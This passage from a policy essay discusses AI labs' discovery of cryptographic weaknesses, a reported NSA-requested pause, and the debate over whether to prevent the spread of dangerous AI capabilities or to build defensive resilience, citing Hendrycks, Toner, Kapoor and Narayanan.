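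In July 2026, Anthropic published two such attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped designers and put hardly anyone at risk.

Later findings were more serious. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the official standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates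 of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

According to VandeHei, the companies had told officials that they hadn't broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them paused. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

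The same sources said the NSA was considering more lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters couldn't tell whether these rules would be binding. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when.

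Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people come to trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

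History mostly supports them, but the delay can be long. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently published essentially the same method four years later. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974 and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics rediscovered it and published it in about 1990, roughly sixteen years later. With AI systems doing the searching, it would be surprising if a secret of this kind lasted nearly as long now.

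Whether the pause makes sense depends on how officials expect China to get the knowledge. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories keep working on cryptography themselves, a 60-day pause uses up two thirds of that lead. If they would have to steal the result, the pause helps, because there is nothing to steal until the work is done. Two of the laboratories reported to have paused wrote the companies' joint statement, yet it is closer to Goldwasser's view and cites her.

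Keeping the method secret doesn't hide that a weakness exists. The government announced on 2 December that some cryptography was weaker than people had thought. Rivals now know there is something to find, as they did after the first atomic bomb.

The lasting remedy is to replace the weak mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new encryption standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. In a July post quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there was no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the move to new standards was already under way. But new encryption protects only new messages, and anyone who recorded old ones can keep them until someone finds a way to read them.

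### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for preventing spread. They want governments to track advanced chips and developers to lock down the weights of models that people could misuse. They also want safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. They believe attackers have the advantage in both biology and attacks on infrastructure, partly because a terrorist group has to succeed only once. A pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and a power station may run outdated software for years because its owner can't shut it down for updates.

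Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees with them about the danger but not about the remedy. Helen Toner is a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. She distinguishes between keeping watch on the frontier, which always needs enormous computing clusters, and blocking a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. If the computing needed halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, one that costs $100 million today costs:

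- $12.5 million after two years (three halvings)
- about $1.6 million after four years (six halvings)

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large field, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become both more intrusive and less effective.

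Toner would rather treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She supports limited delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. She admits that her plan may fail if AI advances very fast, and that it doesn't address the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

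Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about the power governments would need. In their Knight Institute essay, they argue that a serious attempt to stop the spread would mean licensing models and restricting published weights, and might lead to limits on where researchers can travel. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A defence that depends on keeping models scarce could also fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train them.

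Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available and call resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Resilience is much harder to order than restrictions on a few AI companies, because thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government isn't good at organising this sort of thing.

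Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing models openly makes society safer, because more people can examine them for flaws and large institutions with plenty of computing power can hold off small attackers who use the same models. He added that hostile states would probably steal closed weights anyway, so keeping models closed would mainly deprive everyone else of them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

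### The facts they disagree about

Much of the argument is about how long a barrier lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan think that trying to prevent spread delays it by a few months at most, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking supports them. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that this estimate reflects a world in which companies publish weights freely and Chinese developers can rent American chips. Nobody has tried the stricter system they propose, so it could delay spread for longer. The delay would probably still be temporary, because algorithms would keep improving.

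A delay helps little if defenders don't use it. In August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signatories too wrote of a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Because defences against a pathogen take much longer to prepare than software fixes, the case for preventing the spread of AI capabilities is stronger in biology than in hacking.

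The two sides also disagree about who gains when attackers and defenders have the same tool. Kapoor and Narayanan point to programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have ended up helping defenders more, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But the early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences caught up. Officials at the NCSC see attackers using AI more freely than defenders can, which suggests that AI may be in a similar early phase.

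It is also unclear how often the lack of a model is what stops an attacker. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a similar group with advice from an AI could do far more harm. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, and that governments can make each of these harder to get without restricting AI.

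Experiments can partly settle whether a model's weights should be kept private. Developers have begun to run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. If novices with a model did no better at laboratory work than novices with a search engine, there would be little reason to restrict that model on biological grounds. If they did much better, the case for keeping its weights private would be stronger, at least until vaccines and screening of DNA orders were ready.
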